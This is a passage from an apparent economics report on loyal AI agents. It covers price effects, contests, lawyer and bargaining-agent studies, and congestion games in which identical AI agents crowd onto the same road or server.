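Treating price effects and unpriced costs alike leads to bad advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists both a rival's lost revenue and the risk to workers from a faulty safety-critical part as effects of an agent's order on people who never authorised it. It says that the usual remedies of liability and regulation apply. Those remedies make sense for the workers, but if shoppers had to compensate every shop they stopped using, hardly anyone could afford to switch to a cheaper one. The law mostly doesn't require such compensation. Cornell (2020), in *Competition Wrongs*, observes that a firm that ruins its rivals by selling something better or cheaper is not liable to them for it.

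### When price effects waste something

Price effects net out only if prices reflect what things are worth to the people who buy them. Prices stop doing this when buyers cannot see quality or people cannot insure against a risk, and Greenwald and Stiglitz show that price changes can then cause real losses.

Take a market with 100 used laptops and 100 buyers. Seventy laptops are good and worth $500 to a buyer, and thirty are faulty and worth $100. Only the owners know which are which. A laptop picked at random is worth $380 on average, and the price is $300. Then shopping agents find ten of the buyers a better deal on new laptops, and the price of used ones slips to $290. Several things follow:

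1. The 90 remaining buyers save $10 each, and their sellers lose $10 each. This part nets out.
2. Ten owners of good laptops, who wanted at least $295, keep them. They lose only $5 each, because they had barely wanted to sell.
3. The 90 laptops still on sale now include 60 good ones instead of 70, so their average value falls from $380 to about $367.
4. The remaining buyers therefore get laptops worth $1,200 less in total than before, and nobody receives the $1,200.

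In Greenwald and Stiglitz's terms, average quality is part of z, and the price change altered it. If buyers could see which laptops were good, good and faulty ones would sell at different prices, and nobody's purchase would change what other people got for their money. The ten buyers who left did nothing wrong, and their agents served them well. They had no way of knowing that leaving would mean worse laptops for the others.

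Insurance can produce a similar loss. Greenwald and Stiglitz point out that drivers with insurance don't bear the full cost of their accidents. If agents found everyone cheaper whisky, drinkers would gain from the lower price and shops would lose, but any extra accidents would also raise premiums for people who don't drink.

Missing insurance markets cause a subtler problem. In *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, Lee and Zeckhauser (1982) imagine two groups of producers. Each group makes one good, but everyone wants some of both. There are two equally likely kinds of year, and each group is more productive in a different one. Producers must divide their effort between the two kinds of year before they know which is coming, and nobody can buy insurance. To protect themselves, they put a lot of effort into the kind of year in which they are less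 productive.

All of them would be better off if they all took more risk. If the first group put more effort into its good years, its product would be cheaper in those years, when the second group is poor, and more expensive in the other years, when the second group can afford it. The second group could do the same for the first. Buyers' and sellers' gains and losses from the price changes would still cancel out, but the money would more often go to whoever needs it most that year. With insurance, the two groups would already have arranged this, and the price changes would add no benefit. Without it, no single producer has a reason to consider the effect, and neither would a loyal agent advising that producer.

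The gain in this example is small, equivalent to giving everyone about 0.25% more of both goods. In a second example with different numbers, the producers take too much risk, so we cannot say in general whether producers should be pushed to take more risk or less.

One agent's purchase barely moves a price in a large economy, but the larger the market, the more people each tiny change affects. An order that raises a price by a hundredth of a cent for a million buyers still costs them $100 in total. Greenwald and Stiglitz prove that the total welfare effect does not shrink to nothing as the economy grows. The $100 is only a transfer if nothing else is wrong with the market, but when quality is hidden or insurance is missing, the price change can also cause a net loss.

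They also judge markets by constrained efficiency rather than against an all-knowing ideal. By this standard, a market is inefficient if a government could make everyone better off by using taxes and subsidies, even while the hidden information stays hidden and the missing markets stay missing. A government almost always could, at least in principle. In the laptop market, any small tax or subsidy that raised average quality would help. But their models mostly contain one imperfection at a time, and they accept that such simple advice would not hold with several at once. Their result refutes the blanket claim that price effects are harmless, but it doesn't support every complaint about a price. Someone who objects to a price effect on grounds of efficiency should be able to identify something it made worse, such as the average quality of laptops.

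### Ann and Bob

A price effect can also ruin someone in a market that works perfectly. In *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, Endörfer and Larue (2022) use a story about two apple growers to criticise Heath's duty not to exploit market failures, which they also find too demanding. Ann grows red apples and has no savings, while Bob grows a new blue variety and has plenty. Red apples go out of fashion and their price collapses. Ann loses her only income and starves, and Bob prospers. The market is perfectly competitive throughout, and the outcome is Pareto efficient both before and after the change. An outcome in which Ann survived and Bob was worse off would also be efficient, but not more efficient. Heath's duty therefore does nothing for Ann, because there is no market failure to exploit.

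*When Jack and Jill Make a Deal* (Hausman 1992) had raised the wider issue thirty years earlier. Hausman argues that spillovers are the norm in human affairs, and that natural-rights theories and welfare economics both go badly wrong by treating them as exceptions. He questions why economists should take price effects less seriously than other spillovers, and attributes their lack of interest to the disappearance of price effects in static equilibrium models. But markets take time to adjust, and Ann has to eat in the meantime. Hausman cites Amartya Sen's work on famines and holds that mass starvation is a question of justice, a premise he considers about as secure as any in ethics.

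Wilkinson describes one of those famines, in Bengal in 1943. Bengal harvested its largest rice crop to date that year, but hoarding, panic buying, speculation and inflation pushed the price beyond the reach of the poorest, and about three million people died. The famine shows how much harm a price rise can do, but wartime Bengal was hardly a perfectly competitive market, so Ann's case is better proof that efficiency and starvation can go together.

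Heath accepts that competition harms the losers, but argues that the benefits of competition as a whole outweigh the harm. He admits that this treats the competitors partly as instruments. Endörfer and Larue reply that shoppers gained nothing from the move from red apples to blue. That may be true if only fashion changed, but it is much less plausible in Endörfer's version from a year earlier, where a company selling good, cheap pears sets up beside Ann's stall and shoppers clearly gain. Heath is also defending the whole practice of competition, which can be worth having even if some of its results are bad.

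But a society can keep the benefits of competition without letting Ann starve, by letting the pear company sell its pears and paying Ann an income while she finds other work. Heath also mentions redistribution as a remedy, citing the second welfare theorem. Endörfer and Larue reply that Bob might then lose more in tax than he gained from the market, in which case he has no reason to regard the market as good for everyone. This is a difficulty for Heath, who wants a justification that nobody has grounds to reject. It matters less to a defender of loyal agents who already accepts that efficiency is good only from a fair starting point, though that defender still needs someone to pay Ann.

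In *The Moral Status of Pecuniary Externalities*, Kogelmann and Carroll (2024) doubt that the pear company harms Ann in any sense that would justify state interference. If she had a right not to face competition, so would the company, and her own stall would violate it. The severity of her loss does not show that she was wronged either, since a pop star who retires may devastate millions of fans without wronging any of them. They add that few price effects are as dire as Ann's, and that in a normal labour market she could expect to find another job. These arguments are persuasive about what the company owes Ann, but they do little to support the invisible-hand argument, which promises a good outcome for everyone, because an outcome can be terrible even if nobody has violated anyone's rights.

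Price effects do not always favour the rich. When Western shoppers took up quinoa, its price rose from $350 to a peak of $2,770 a tonne, and commentators feared malnutrition in Peru and Bolivia, where it was a staple. Wilkinson reports that the farmers who grew it were among the poorest people there, and that in Peru they earned about a third as much as the people who ate it. The farmers gained a great deal, and even local consumers as a group ended up wealthier. He estimates that each extra $10 spent on quinoa moves at least $13.90 from consumers to producers, because it raises the price for every buyer. For wheat, he finds that the money flows mostly from poor to rich, by between $5 and $67 for every $10 spent.

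### Which complaints defeat the argument

The invisible-hand argument needs real markets to come close to the theorem's conditions. Some do not, as the cases of the supplier with the full inbox and the travellers who stayed at home while rooms stood empty show. Redistribution cannot recover the supplier's lost hour or the unused room nights. Any unpriced cost, however small, means that the theorem no longer applies. Whether loyal agents do more harm than good in such a market depends on how the cost compares with what they save their clients.

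The traveller who paid $120 and the seller who got $70 are complaining about distribution. They dispute the claim that an efficient outcome is a good one, not the claim that the outcome is efficient. The strength of their case depends on who got the money. The traveller has a better case if she is a nurse and the hotel belongs to a billionaire than if she is a billionaire and the hotel belongs to a nurse. To show that the outcome was also inefficient, either would need evidence of a loss like the one in the laptop market.

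Ann's complaint is also compatible with efficiency, but it is far more serious. Someone who doesn't care about equality and is content for Bob to be rich can still object that Ann starves. The remedy is for her to have an income, rather than to ban pears or the agents that find them. Until she has an income, a defender of loyal agents cannot call the outcome good by an impartial standard.

An applicant who loses a job to a better candidate and finds similar work a week later has neither kind of complaint, because the employer has the better worker and the applicant is hardly poorer. The applicant is disappointed, but the other candidate would have been too if rejected.

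## Contests in which one client's gain is another's loss

The rejected applicant has no complaint about losing, but all the applicants may regret what they spent trying to beat one another. The same regret can arise in any contest, meaning a competition in which parties spend effort to win a prize that their effort does not make larger. Corchón's survey *The theory of contests* distinguishes contests, in which people fight over who gets the rights to things, from markets, in which people trade those rights. His examples of contests include lawsuits, lobbying and election advertising.

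Many of the prizes are positional goods, a term the economist Fred Hirsch introduced in the 1970s for goods whose value to one person depends on how they compare with what others have. Only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth, however hard they all try. If one person in a crowd stands on tiptoe, she sees better, but if everyone does, no one sees better and everyone is less comfortable. The economist Robert Frank later compared the pursuit of such goods to an arms race, in which each side's new weapons cancel out the other's and both have less to spend on everything else.

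Ordinary market competition differs from these contests because when sellers undercut one another, customers gain what the sellers lose. But if two kettle sellers each spend $5,000 on advertisements that only draw customers away from the other, the sellers are together $10,000 worse off and the customers gain nothing.

### Why cheaper effort does not reduce spending

Ana and Ben both claim a strip of land between their gardens, which is worth $1,000 to each. A tribunal will decide, and each can pay for legal research and argument. In Gordon Tullock's contest model, each party's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, so if Ana makes three times as much effort as Ben, she has a three in four chance of winning.

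Suppose n parties compete for a prize V and each unit of effort costs c. If party i makes xᵢ units of effort and everyone together makes X, its average gain is V·xᵢ/X − c·xᵢ. One more unit raises its chance of winning by about (X − xᵢ)/X², so the party keeps adding effort until V(X − xᵢ)/X² = c. The parties are all alike, so each makes the same effort x, and X = nx. The condition then becomes V(n − 1)/(n²x) = c, which gives:

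- effort by each party: x = (n − 1)V/(n²c)
- spending by each party: cx = (n − 1)V/n²
- total spending: (n − 1)V/n

Ana and Ben therefore spend $250 each, which together is half the value of the land. If Ben spends $250, Ana gains $250 on average by spending the same, but only $244 by spending $200 and $245 by spending $300. If ten people claimed the land, each would spend $90, for a total of $900. Each would gain $10 on average, compared with $100 if they had drawn lots.

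The cost of effort, c, does not appear in the formulas for spending. If AI cuts the cost of a unit of legal work from a dollar to a cent, Ana and Ben each buy 25,000 units instead of 250 and still spend $250. The outcome depends only on each side's share of the total effort, and when both sides can buy a hundred times more, $250 buys the same share as before.

Things look very different when only one of them has the cheaper agent. Corchón also solves the model for unequal rivals, and his formulas give these results:

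| Who has the cheaper agent | Ana's chance of winning | Total spending | Ana's average gain | Ben's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | $500 | $250 | $250 |
| Only Ana | 99% | $20 | $980 | $0.10 |
| Both | 50% | $500 | $250 | $250 |

Each of them wants the cheaper agent whatever the other does, and when both have it they are back where they started, minus any subscription fee. The table also raises a problem for Goodin's condition that everybody should have a representative. Total surplus in the table is highest when Ben has almost no chance of winning. Giving him an equally good agent makes the odds fair again but brings back nearly all the wasted spending.

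Some spending is a transfer rather than waste in the economist's sense. If the agents' supplier charges $250 for work that costs it $50, the other $200 is a transfer to the supplier, like the extra money the hotels received from higher room prices. That transfer doesn't make Ana and Ben any better off. If they bid for the land in an ordinary auction, however, only the winner would pay, and the money would go to the seller.

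### Caps, entry and resale

The result depends on several assumptions, and the most important for AI agents is that nothing limits effort. Suppose the tribunal accepts at most 250 units of effort from each side, perhaps by limiting the length of submissions. When a unit costs a dollar, the limit changes nothing, because Ana and Ben would stop at 250 anyway. When a unit costs a cent, both would like to do far more but can't, so their total spending falls from $500 to $5. A limit set at the old level of effort lets the parties keep the whole saving from cheaper work.

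Diminishing returns to effort help less. If four times as much effort counts only twice as much with the tribunal, total spending halves, to $250 for two parties and $450 for ten. But total spending still does not depend on c, so making effort cheaper does not reduce it further.

Cheaper effort can even increase spending if the tribunal also considers evidence the parties already have. Suppose each party has old deeds that count for as much as 100 units of effort. If a unit costs $2.50 or more, neither party buys any, and the tribunal decides based on the deeds. At $1 a unit, each buys 150 units and spends $150. At one cent a unit, each buys 24,900 units and spends $249, because the deeds now count for almost nothing beside the new arguments.

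The number of contestants may also change. In Corchón's model, people choose between a contest and productive work, and they enter the contest until the two pay equally well. For a $1,000 prize, ten people enter if each could earn $10 elsewhere in the same time. If an agent does most of the work, so that entering takes only $2.50 worth of its client's time, twenty people enter, and total spending on the contest rises from $900 to $950.

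The Coase theorem assumes that rights are clear. Corchón's most surprising result is that when they are not, easy bargaining can make the fight over them worse. Suppose the disputed land is worth $1,000 to Ana but only $100 to Ben. If they can't trade afterwards, Ben has little to fight for. Together they spend $91 on the fight, and Ana wins 91% of the time. If they can trade freely and would split the difference, Ben could sell the land to Ana for $550. Winning is then worth $550 to each of them, because Ana would avoid having to pay Ben, and together they spend $275. The table compares the total surplus with what they would get from tossing a coin for the land.

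| | No resale | Free resale |
|---|---|---|
| **Coin toss** | $550 | $1,000 |
| **Contest** | $827 | $725 |

Without resale, the contest is worth its cost because it usually gives the land to the person who values it more. With free resale, Ana always ends up with the land, so the contest adds nothing and costs three times as much. Agents that make bargaining nearly free, as Krier hopes, would therefore need clear starting rights more than people do now, because they would have more reason to fight over unclear ones.

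### Fixed sums and better trades

Negotiation is partly a contest. If a seller would accept $18,000 for a car and a buyer would pay $22,000, a deal creates $4,000 of surplus, and every dollar one agent gains for its client on the price comes from the other client. Money spent on sharper agents is a loss for the two clients together, as it was for Ana and Ben.

But most deals involve more than a price. Suppose the seller would pay $300 to keep the car for another two weeks, and the buyer would accept $50 to wait. An agent that discovers this can make the two clients $250 better off in total. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that AI can help with such trades. In the study, 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three. Depending on the game, the AI could advise players, coach them, or act for them as a delegate, and players chose privately on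 each turn whether to use it. The AI's proposals created more joint surplus than the players' own in every condition. Yet players who received advice or coaching often changed or ignored it, and so ended up with roughly the trades that people make unaided. The paper attributes the advantage of delegation to skipping this step, though it calls the gains to individual players only suggestive.

Strong advocates can also reduce the surplus by failing to agree. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared three kinds of bargainer under identical conditions. Algorithms that calculated how to maximise their surplus bargained aggressively and often rejected offers, people made concessions for the sake of fairness, and language models accepted most offers. Language models therefore seem unlikely to cause many deadlocks by default, but their users can choose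 tougher agents. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, model the design of agents as a game between the people the agents serve, and show that its equilibria can be bad for everyone. The two stubborn bicycle agents described earlier are a small example.

### What lawyers did for their clients

Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl's *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* provides good evidence on what happens when one or both sides of a dispute hire lawyers. It uses data on 814 pay disputes between New Jersey public employers and their workers, mainly police officers, from 1978 to 1995. In each dispute, an arbitrator had to choose either the employer's proposed pay rise or the union's. The paper also includes earlier data on dismissed workers and on civil claims in Pittsburgh. The figures below are for the party named in the first column.

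| | Neither side has a lawyer | Only this party does | Only its opponent does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New Jersey employers:** disputes won | 41% | 71% | 19% | 45% |
| **Unions defending dismissed workers:** cases won | 57% | 75% | 46% | 65% |
| **Pittsburgh plaintiffs:** share of claim awarded | 60% | 82% | 24% | 65% |

In each row, a lawyer helps a lot against an opponent without one. When both sides have lawyers, the result is close to the result when neither does, and the difference is not statistically significant.

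Both sides in New Jersey had a very strong incentive to hire a lawyer. After allowing for the parties' offers, Ashenfelter and colleagues estimate that a union's lawyer raised the pay award by about 2.1 percentage points and an employer's lawyer lowered it by about 2.5. They value a permanent 1% rise at $2,000 to $3,000 per officer. For a force of twenty officers, a lawyer was therefore worth at least $84,000 to the union and cost about $5,000. Employers paid up to $15,000. If both sides hired lawyers, they could spend $20,000 and end up with roughly the same pay rise as if neither had.

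Pittsburgh plaintiffs had a weaker reason to hire a lawyer first. If a plaintiff's lawyer takes a third of the award, the plaintiff keeps about 55% of the claim when only she has a lawyer, slightly less than the 60% she would get if neither side had one. She might gladly agree to do without. But the defendant can cut the award from 60% to 24% by hiring a lawyer, and she then keeps 43% if she hires one too and only 24% if she doesn't. Both therefore hire, unless his lawyer is extremely expensive.

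Nobody assigned lawyers to these cases at random, so some of the differences may come from which cases attracted lawyers. Ashenfelter and colleagues point out that lawyers may refuse weak cases, and that a father who hires a lawyer in a custody dispute may simply want custody more than one who doesn't. They cite a few studies that offered lawyers at random to groups including tenants and young people accused of crimes, and these studies tended to find a benefit. They suggest that a lawyer helps the client, but they don't test whether the effects of two opposing lawyers cancel out. The main evidence for that is that outcomes are similar when neither side has a lawyer and when both do.

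In the early years of the New Jersey system, lawyers seem to have benefited the two sides jointly by talking clients out of unrealistic offers. Over time, however, nearly everyone hired one, and the researchers conclude that an agreement to do without lawyers would have saved money without changing the results.

AI could make this waste very small. If each side needs one competent representative and a program can do the job for $10, the two sides spend $20 instead of $20,000. But Ashenfelter and colleagues also consider the case in which spending more on a representative moves the award further. Each side then spends until another dollar would gain it only a dollar, and cheap representation may lead the sides to buy far more of it instead of saving money. Which happens depends largely on whether the procedure limits what each side can submit.

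### AI agents that bargain

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models bargain over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and houses. Every model played buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, the buyer's agent knew its client's budget, and the two agents had at most thirty rounds to agree on a price. The researchers then compared strong and weak agents, using DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and only the 39 negotiations that all the compared pairings had completed. Sellers with a weak agent received 7% to 14% less than when both agents were strong, and buyers with a weak agent paid 1% to 2% more.

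Weak buyers probably lost less because buyers had little to gain from haggling. Even the strong buyer got only about 6% off the list price from the strong seller, so a buyer who didn't haggle at all would have paid little more. In a market where list prices leave more room for haggling, a weak buying agent could cost its client more.

Since these agents bargained only over price, the gaps are transfers from one client to the other. The net losses came from sales that should have happened but didn't. GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per sale of any seller but closed few sales, so other models earned more in total. Some buyers' agents kept haggling after the seller had named a final price, until the thirty rounds ran out, mostly when the buyer's budget was low. In some of the trials the budget was below the seller's cost, so no good deal was possible and the extra rounds wasted only computing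 time.

Today's best models are much stronger than any of these nine, but they still differ in how well they negotiate. *AgenticPay* (Liu, Gu and Song, 2026) tested leading models on more than 110 tasks, from one buyer facing one seller to whole markets, and found large differences in performance.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal agents with real belongings. For a week in December 2025, the company's Claude models bought and sold for 69 of its employees, each with $100 to spend. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting their clients along the way. Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for comparison, and in two of the four, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its best. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer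 paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. In one version, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and in another, Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

These two effects nearly cancel, as the lawyers' did. By these figures, the price would change by only about 23 cents if both sides of a sale upgraded from Haiku to Opus. Each client would have had a good reason to pay for the upgrade, but neither would have got a much better price. The stronger model may still have been worth something to both, since its users also completed about two more deals each, although some of those deals may have come at other users' expense.

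People with the weaker agent mostly did not notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals almost the same as Opus users did, and of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. This might slow an arms race, because people who don't know they are losing have little reason to upgrade, but they would still be getting worse deals. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and companies buying agents in bulk would probably compare results more carefully.

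Clients can compete on the instructions they give their agents as well as on the quality of the model. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents to bargain over a used Toyota, with $4,000 of surplus to divide. If the agents failed to agree, both clients got nothing. The writers could test their instructions as often as they liked, and they earned more if their agents won more. According to eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by a company that sells simulated shoppers, 299 people wrote instructions, another 304 bargained in person, and all the agents ran on the same model. About 35% of the deals between people split the surplus evenly, compared with 14% of the deals between agents.

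About 73% of the variation in how the agents divided the surplus depended on who had written the instructions. Measured traits, such as personality and negotiating experience, explained only about 17%. The researchers call the skill of getting an agent to do what one wants "machine fluency" and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality. eLLMo reports that women who bargained in person as sellers did worse than men, but that agents instructed by women as sellers did better than those instructed by men, even though the agents did not know who had written their instructions.

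Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference, whereas Anthropic found that the model mattered and that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different kinds of instructions. Anthropic wrote its agents' instructions from short interviews with volunteers and tested only the effect of making them aggressive, while Imas's participants wrote and refined whole strategies. A good plan for making concessions could well help an agent more than an order to be tough. In *Agentic Interactions*, a summary of a talk by Imas, Bronevetsky (2026) expects these differences to shrink as developers train agents specifically to negotiate, because the agents will then depend less on how their clients phrase things.

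If that happens, clients who are bad at writing instructions will gain, and everyone may save some time. While the differences last, an hour spent perfecting instructions is contest effort. It can win a client several hundred dollars of the $4,000, but it doesn't increase that total unless it prevents a breakdown.

### When outsiders gain from a contest

A defender of loyal agents can reply that contests often benefit people who are not competing in them. Heath's test is the right one here. It counts a competition as healthy if outsiders gain more than the competitors lose. Corchón makes a similar distinction. He defines contests more broadly than this report does, including competitions to host the Olympic Games or win a patent, in which effort can produce something valuable. He thinks a planner who cared about social welfare would stop many fights over monopoly rights but might subsidise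 research contests.

Suppose two building firms compete for a contract to build a town library. The contract is worth $1 million in profit, and the firms' chances of winning follow Tullock's formula. Their agents spend $500,000 between them. If they spend it on better designs, and the winning design saves the town $2 million in heating, the contest is well worth having, even though the town never uses the loser's design. If they spend it on lobbying the council, the town gains nothing from the spending. The agents are equally loyal in both cases, and the firms' profits are the same.

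Even a useful contest can have too many entrants. With ten firms instead of two, total spending would rise from $500,000 to $900,000. The eight extra firms are worth having only if they raise the value of the winning design by more than $400,000. The town may not mind either way, since the firms bear the cost.

Cheap AI effort makes the difference between useful and useless contests much larger. If design work or lobbying becomes a hundred times cheaper, the two firms still spend $500,000 but get a hundred times as much of it. In a design contest, the extra work goes into the designs the town chooses between, which could benefit the town enormously until more work stops improving the building. In a lobbying contest, the councillors face a hundred times as much lobbying.

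## Congestion when agents share limited capacity

People who share a road or a server can harm one another just by using it at the same time, even though, unlike the two building firms, they usually aren't trying to beat each other. Congestion is the loss that each user of a limited resource imposes on the other users. It affects roads, computing clusters, clinic calendars and, in a different way, overloaded inboxes. Researchers study it with congestion games, in which each party chooses among several resources and the loss from using each resource depends on how many parties choose it.

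### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic example in 1920. Two roads lead from a suburb to a city. The wide one always takes an hour. On the narrow one, the travel time in hours equals the share of drivers who use it, so the trip takes half an hour if half of them do and an hour if they all do. Since the narrow road is never slower, drivers who care only about their own trips all take it, and everyone needs an hour. If half of them took the wide road instead, those drivers would still need an hour, but the other half would need only 30 minutes, and the average would fall to 45 minutes.

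When everyone is on the narrow road, nobody can save time by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The price of anarchy is the average travel time in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible average, which here is 1/0.75, or 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, prove that this ratio is at most 4/3 in any road network if each road's travel time rises in a straight line with its traffic and each driver is a tiny part of that traffic.

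The bound fails for the many resources, including websites, that work well until they are nearly full and then slow down sharply. Suppose the narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours when a share x of the drivers use it. With 80% of them on it, the trip takes about six minutes. Selfish drivers still all take it and need an hour each, but if 21% of them used the wide road, the average would be 17 minutes. The price of anarchy is then about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the curve gets steeper. But Roughgarden and Tardos prove that, for curves of any shape, selfish drivers never spend more time in total than twice as many drivers would if a planner chose all their routes.

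In Pigou's original example, an extra driver on the narrow road slows everyone else on it slightly. If a share x of the drivers are already there, these delays add up to x hours, all of which fall on other drivers. A toll worth half an hour of a driver's time would produce the best split between the roads, but the drivers would gain only if they got the money back.

### When every driver gets good advice

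Now suppose 30% of the drivers take the wide road because they have never heard of the narrow one. They need an hour, and the other 70% need 0.7 hours. The average is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79 hours, close to the best possible. Then every driver gets a perfectly loyal adviser that knows both roads. The advisers send everyone down the narrow road, and the average rises to 1 hour. The 30% take as long as before, and the other 70% each lose 18 minutes.

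None of the advisers made a mistake. The first client to hear about the narrow road saved 18 minutes by switching to it, but added a total of 42 minutes to the trips of the drivers already on it. The table shows how trip times change, in minutes, as more drivers learn of the road.

| Share who know the narrow road | Trip for those who know | Trip for the others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60 | 60 |
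| 10% | 6 | 60 | 54.6 |
| 50% | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| 70% | 42 | 60 | 47.4 |
| All | 60 | – | 60 |

Good advice therefore helps a lot when few people have it. Once more than half have it, giving it to more people does harm, and when everyone has it the whole benefit is gone.

The newly advised drivers in this example lose nothing, but in other cases extra information can harm even the people who receive it. In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) prove that such harm is impossible in a restricted class of networks but occurs in every other network for some combination of travel times. They think few real road networks belong to that class.

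The mathematician Dietrich Braess found the basic case in 1968. Suppose two routes lead to the city, one along a narrow road and then a wide one, the other along a wide road and then a narrow one. Travel times are as in Pigou's example, so when drivers split evenly, each trip takes 1.5 hours. Then one agent discovers a short lane between the midpoints of the two routes, which lets its client use both narrow roads and arrive in an hour. Once every agent has found the lane, all the traffic uses both narrow roads and every trip takes 2 hours. Going back to an old route would also take 2 hours, so no agent can do better for its client by avoiding the lane. Each client's trip is now half an hour longer than before the lane was discovered, even though every agent gave correct and faithful advice.

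Whether this happens in a real city depends on its roads and on how much drivers already know. *Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications* (Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen, 2016) modelled Los Angeles with some drivers who knew little about its smaller roads. In the model, wider use of routing apps reduced both average travel times and total distance driven, as expected if the city were still in the upper rows of the table.

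Some evidence from real traffic also suggests that a single adviser can reduce congestion by considering all its users together. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in ten US cities. On some days, Google Maps steered drivers away from about 100 congested stretches of road per city, onto routes that took a similar time. This changed the advice for fewer than 2% of trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted stretches and by about 0.35% on all the affected roads, including those that took the diverted traffic. These gains are small, but so was the change, and it added little to the diverted drivers' travel times. A program that advises much of a city can do this far more easily than a thousand separate advisers can.

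### Copies of one model

In Pigou's example, the advisers know all the facts and choose well for their clients, so the loss comes entirely from conflicting interests and counts directly against loyalty. Groups of agents can also do badly because no agent has the relevant facts or takes responsibility for acting on them, or because copies of one model all make the same choice. More competent agents could avoid these losses while staying just as loyal. One test for distinguishing the two kinds of loss is whether an agent could have done better for its own client by acting differently.

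In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, choose between two identical roads every day. Each road took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times its share of the drivers. An even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip, which is the lowest possible average and also an equilibrium, so loyal agents that chose well would have caused almost no congestion beyond the minimum. Their actual results depended heavily on what they read each morning besides their own recent travel times.

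| Daily message to all agents | Average trip |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, with a warning that many others may follow it | 95 minutes |

Without a message, nearly all the agents switched roads together each morning. With the warning, about 96% of them stayed on one road, apparently because they expected the others to move. When 47 agents were on the crowded road, their trips took 95 minutes, but any one of them could have arrived in 26 by switching alone. This was therefore not an equilibrium, and the agents were failing their own clients by making each day's trip 69 minutes longer than necessary, which continued until the runs ended after 100 days.

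People did much better in the same game, averaging about 62 minutes in groups of 20 whether they were given yesterday's travel times or the tip and warning. Some regularly followed the tip and others regularly avoided it, which may be why they stayed spread out. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people learned to take the road the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes and the agents averaged 80, so the clients of such agents would have done better to choose for themselves.

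Giving the agents different information helped. In groups of 20 that otherwise received yesterday's travel times, warning five agents cut the average trip from 71 minutes to 65, while warning all 20 raised it to 95. The agents had the same goals in every case, so the cause was probably their identical reactions rather than their loyalty. The effect varied a lot between models. The warning added only 3 to 5 minutes for groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, and when GPT-5.4 mini was allowed to reason before choosing, its average with the warning fell to between 70 and 75 minutes. Agents running a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, crowded onto one road at the default reasoning setting even without the warning. All the prompts told agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to try to outguess one another.

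In a later experiment that isolates the cause better, the same researchers gave each of 16 agents one computing job and told it to finish that job before a deadline (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026, *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*). The larger of two servers had just recovered from a failure, but the status report still showed the failure. In the main test, nine jobs remained, with time for one more request each. The larger server could complete six jobs, and the smaller server could complete two.

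The researchers then showed every agent a record of a successful request to the larger server. In four of the five models tested, nearly all the agents chose that server, so they completed about six jobs while the smaller server stood idle. Each agent had a 67% chance of success on the larger server, but would have been certain to succeed if it alone had switched to the smaller one. Agents using the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many requests to the smaller server and completed 4.88 jobs on average.

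Next, the researchers added a random number to each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. When all nine agents in a group saw the same number, GPT-6.1 Sol groups completed an average of 5.12 jobs and Gemini groups completed 5.50. When each agent saw a different number, both averaged 7.25. The two versions used the same numbers equally often, and the agents chose the larger server almost equally often in both. The versions differed only in whether agents in the same group had the same input, so this is very good evidence that identical inputs caused much of the loss. Different numbers alone did not help Claude Haiku 5.5, which still always chose the larger server and improved only with an explicit rule for using the numbers. Telling agents how many others were competing did not solve the problem either.

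Ezaki and colleagues also calculate some benchmarks that show how little of the loss was due to loyalty:

- If all nine agents choose the larger server, they complete 6 jobs.
- If each agent randomises in its own client's interest, knowing the capacities and expecting the others to do the same, they complete 7.29.
- If they all randomise with the probability that is best for the group, they complete 7.40.
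- If someone assigns each agent to a server, they complete 8.

When all the agents make the same choice, they complete 1.29 fewer jobs than competent self-interested agents would, and those agents complete only 0.11 fewer than they would with the best random choice. The remaining 0.6 jobs are lost because the split is left to chance. Even perfectly loyal agents would keep to a good assignment. Putting seven agents on the larger server and two on the smaller fills all eight places, and an agent on the larger server would stay because moving would lower its chance of success from 86% to 67%.

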